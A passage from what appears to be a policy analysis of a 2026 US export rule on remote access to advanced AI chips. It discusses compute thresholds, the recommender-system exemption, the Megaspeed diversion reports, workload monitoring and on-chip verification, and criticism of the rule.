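| One pass through ChatBIT's military dialogues, if they came to 50 million tokens | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 16 seconds |

To finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a developer would need about 35,000 H100s, or 46 times the threshold. Nobody is going to train a leading general-purpose model in a data centre that stays under it. But the threshold won't stop a military laboratory from adapting an open model with its own data, because that work would fit on a handful of chips, which the laboratory could rent or own. The May 2025 statement still applies to that work in principle, if the seller somehow knows about it.

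A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators. Training a very large model across all of them would be difficult, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and networking the sites might make them count as linked. But developers also run many separate experiments and serve finished models to users, and this work is easy to divide between sites.

The threshold is much lower than the one in BIS's May 2025 guidance, which advised sellers to look harder at data centres that could power more than 10 megawatts of servers. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting the rest of the server and the cooling, so a site of that size could run about 7,000 of them, over nine times the new limit. Sellers who relied on the old figure will have to question much smaller customers.

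### The exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 does make one exemption based on purpose. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which predict what a person will click on, watch or buy. These systems are among the largest commercial uses of AI chips, and Chinese companies such as ByteDance run them for customers all over the world.

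There is a good case for the exception. A video app's recommendations have no obvious military value, and without the exception the rule would have forced ordinary consumer businesses out of data centres that now earn money by serving them. Officials in the 1990s treated banks generously for similar reasons.

A bank's encryption was easier to recognise than the training of a recommender, because it could come in a single-purpose product. The same chips can train a recommender or a language model with no change to the equipment. The two jobs are also becoming more alike, as engineers increasingly build recommenders from the same type of neural network as chatbots. Companies that run social media platforms, such as ByteDance, often develop general AI models as well. An operator who rents ByteDance 5,000 chips for recommendations would have to notice if some of them were used for something else.

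### Megaspeed and the declared customer

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, became the best-known test of whether sellers know their customers. Few facts about the case are on record.

The remaining claims about Megaspeed are suspicions and press reports, not findings by a court or regulator that it diverted anything. American officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that Alice Huang helped to arrange $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed and that some of the chips may have gone to China. According to a headline from The Information, carried beside *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, the relationship enabled more than $7 billion in sales to China.

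If the reports are right, and a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, about 400 times the new threshold.

The case also shows why inspectors would struggle under the older rules. If a company like Megaspeed sent chips to China, it would break the law, and an inspector could discover this by counting the chips in the racks. But the inspector would find nothing missing if the company kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to a Chinese developer, who would get nearly all the benefit of owning them. The rental would also have been lawful until November 2026, unless somebody knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use.

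Section 744.24 closes this gap on paper, because the rule now depends on who uses the chips. To find that out, a seller has to check the data centre's contracts and who owns its tenants. Johnson quotes a requirement for "robust due diligence", which covers any direct or indirect ownership or control from the embargoed countries. A seller with billions of dollars at stake will not always check carefully. Cadence's staff in China knew who their customer was and kept selling for five years. Nvidia's position would be worse if the relationship between the two Huangs influenced its checks on Megaspeed, but that has not been established.

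A Chinese developer could also move its headquarters. A start-up that moves from Beijing to Singapore and has no Chinese parent company may pass the test even with the same founders and engineers. Spyware firms similarly chose which country would license them.

### How to check what a cluster is doing

Data-centre operators can check customers in ways that software sellers could not. An operator bills its customer every month, can see the customer's activity and can cut off the service. It can also ask for company records, compare the names in them with the owners of the account that pays, and look at where users log in. These checks work well against careless customers but badly against those who rent through a front company, because it will have real records, real payments and an office in an acceptable country.

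An operator can also use software to guess what kind of job is running from its power use, memory use and network traffic, without reading the customer's data. In a large training run, thousands of chips stay busy for weeks, send one another huge amounts of data, and raise and lower their power use almost in step as they alternate between calculating and waiting. Inference tends to be busier in the daytime, when more people use it, and to involve less traffic between chips.

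Such software would have to be very accurate to be useful on its own. Suppose that 1,000 tenants rent large clusters, that 20 of them are secretly training a forbidden model, and that a classifier labels 95% of each group correctly. It would flag 19 of the 20, but also 49 innocent tenants, so nearly three out of four alarms would be false. Operators could use an alarm as a reason to question a tenant, but not to cut the tenant off.

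A tenant who expects to be watched can also disguise the job. It can add useless calculations to keep power use level, mix training with inference on the same chips, run more slowly, or divide the training into pieces that exchange data less often. All of these methods make the job slower or more expensive, which is some deterrent. Telling a plausible story is cheaper. For example, a tenant with an exemption for recommender systems already has an excuse for what looks like a long training job.

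Even a perfect workload classifier would only separate training from inference, or a recommender from a language model. It could not tell whether a translation model was translating intercepted messages for an intelligence service.

Other proposals put the checks inside the chip. The simplest confirms its location. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds, there and back, puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China. This would be a strong check against smuggling, provided nobody can extract the key. It would not help with renting, because a chip in a Singapore data centre would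 pass even if a Chinese company were renting it.

The chip could instead keep a record of its use. At regular intervals it would sign a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight does. The developer would later give the training data and program to an inspector, who would repeat a small part of the run and check whether the fingerprints matched. If the record also accounted for all the chip's working time, the developer could not have trained a second model in secret. Gomes's proposal for an international body to oversee AI depends on hardware of this general kind.

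A record like that would reveal more about purpose than any other available evidence, because the inspector would see the training data. But developers guard their data closely, and a government that wanted to hide a military project would not let foreigners inspect it. The record would also cover only the model's initial training. None of the January conditions required either kind of on-chip check. BIS could at least have required a test of the location method at the American laboratory that handled the H200s before they left the country.

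### Criticism of the November rule

Some critics object to how the government made the rule. BIS said publicly that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. BIS has the technical staff and licensing experience, but by its own account it was following directions. It also issued the rule without asking for comments first. Johnson notes that agencies often keep this procedure for emergencies, and officials had been discussing remote access for a long time. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

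According to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of existing data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. Operators had relied on BIS's published opinions and could face penalties if the agency now judges their past conduct differently. The House had already voted to give BIS power over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* connects that vote to a perceived gap in the agency's authority. The November rule avoids much of this problem for the future because it regulates the export and transfer of chips, not their rental. BIS's authority may still be questioned if an operator argues that taking on a new tenant does not transfer anything.

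Morrison Foerster also advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS will add up linked data centres, both of which are somewhat arbitrary. The threshold will go out of date as the 40-bit limit on encryption did, and an operator with 750 chips for Chinese tenants has no room to add more.

The same rule requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Customers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller files reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia with less delay than a Malaysian one. BIS gave up the Diffusion Rule partly because it had damaged relations with second-tier countries, but has now created a smaller second tier. The list makes sense as a response to smuggling, but it also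 delays Malaysian operators with honest customers because their neighbours may have smuggled chips.

Those who want tighter controls object instead that Washington was pursuing two policies at once. From January it would sell H200s directly to approved Chinese companies, and from November it required a licence before a data centre in a third country could install the same chips to serve the same companies on a large scale. The two policies are consistent only if officials can monitor use better in China than in Japan or Singapore, but monitoring is harder in China.
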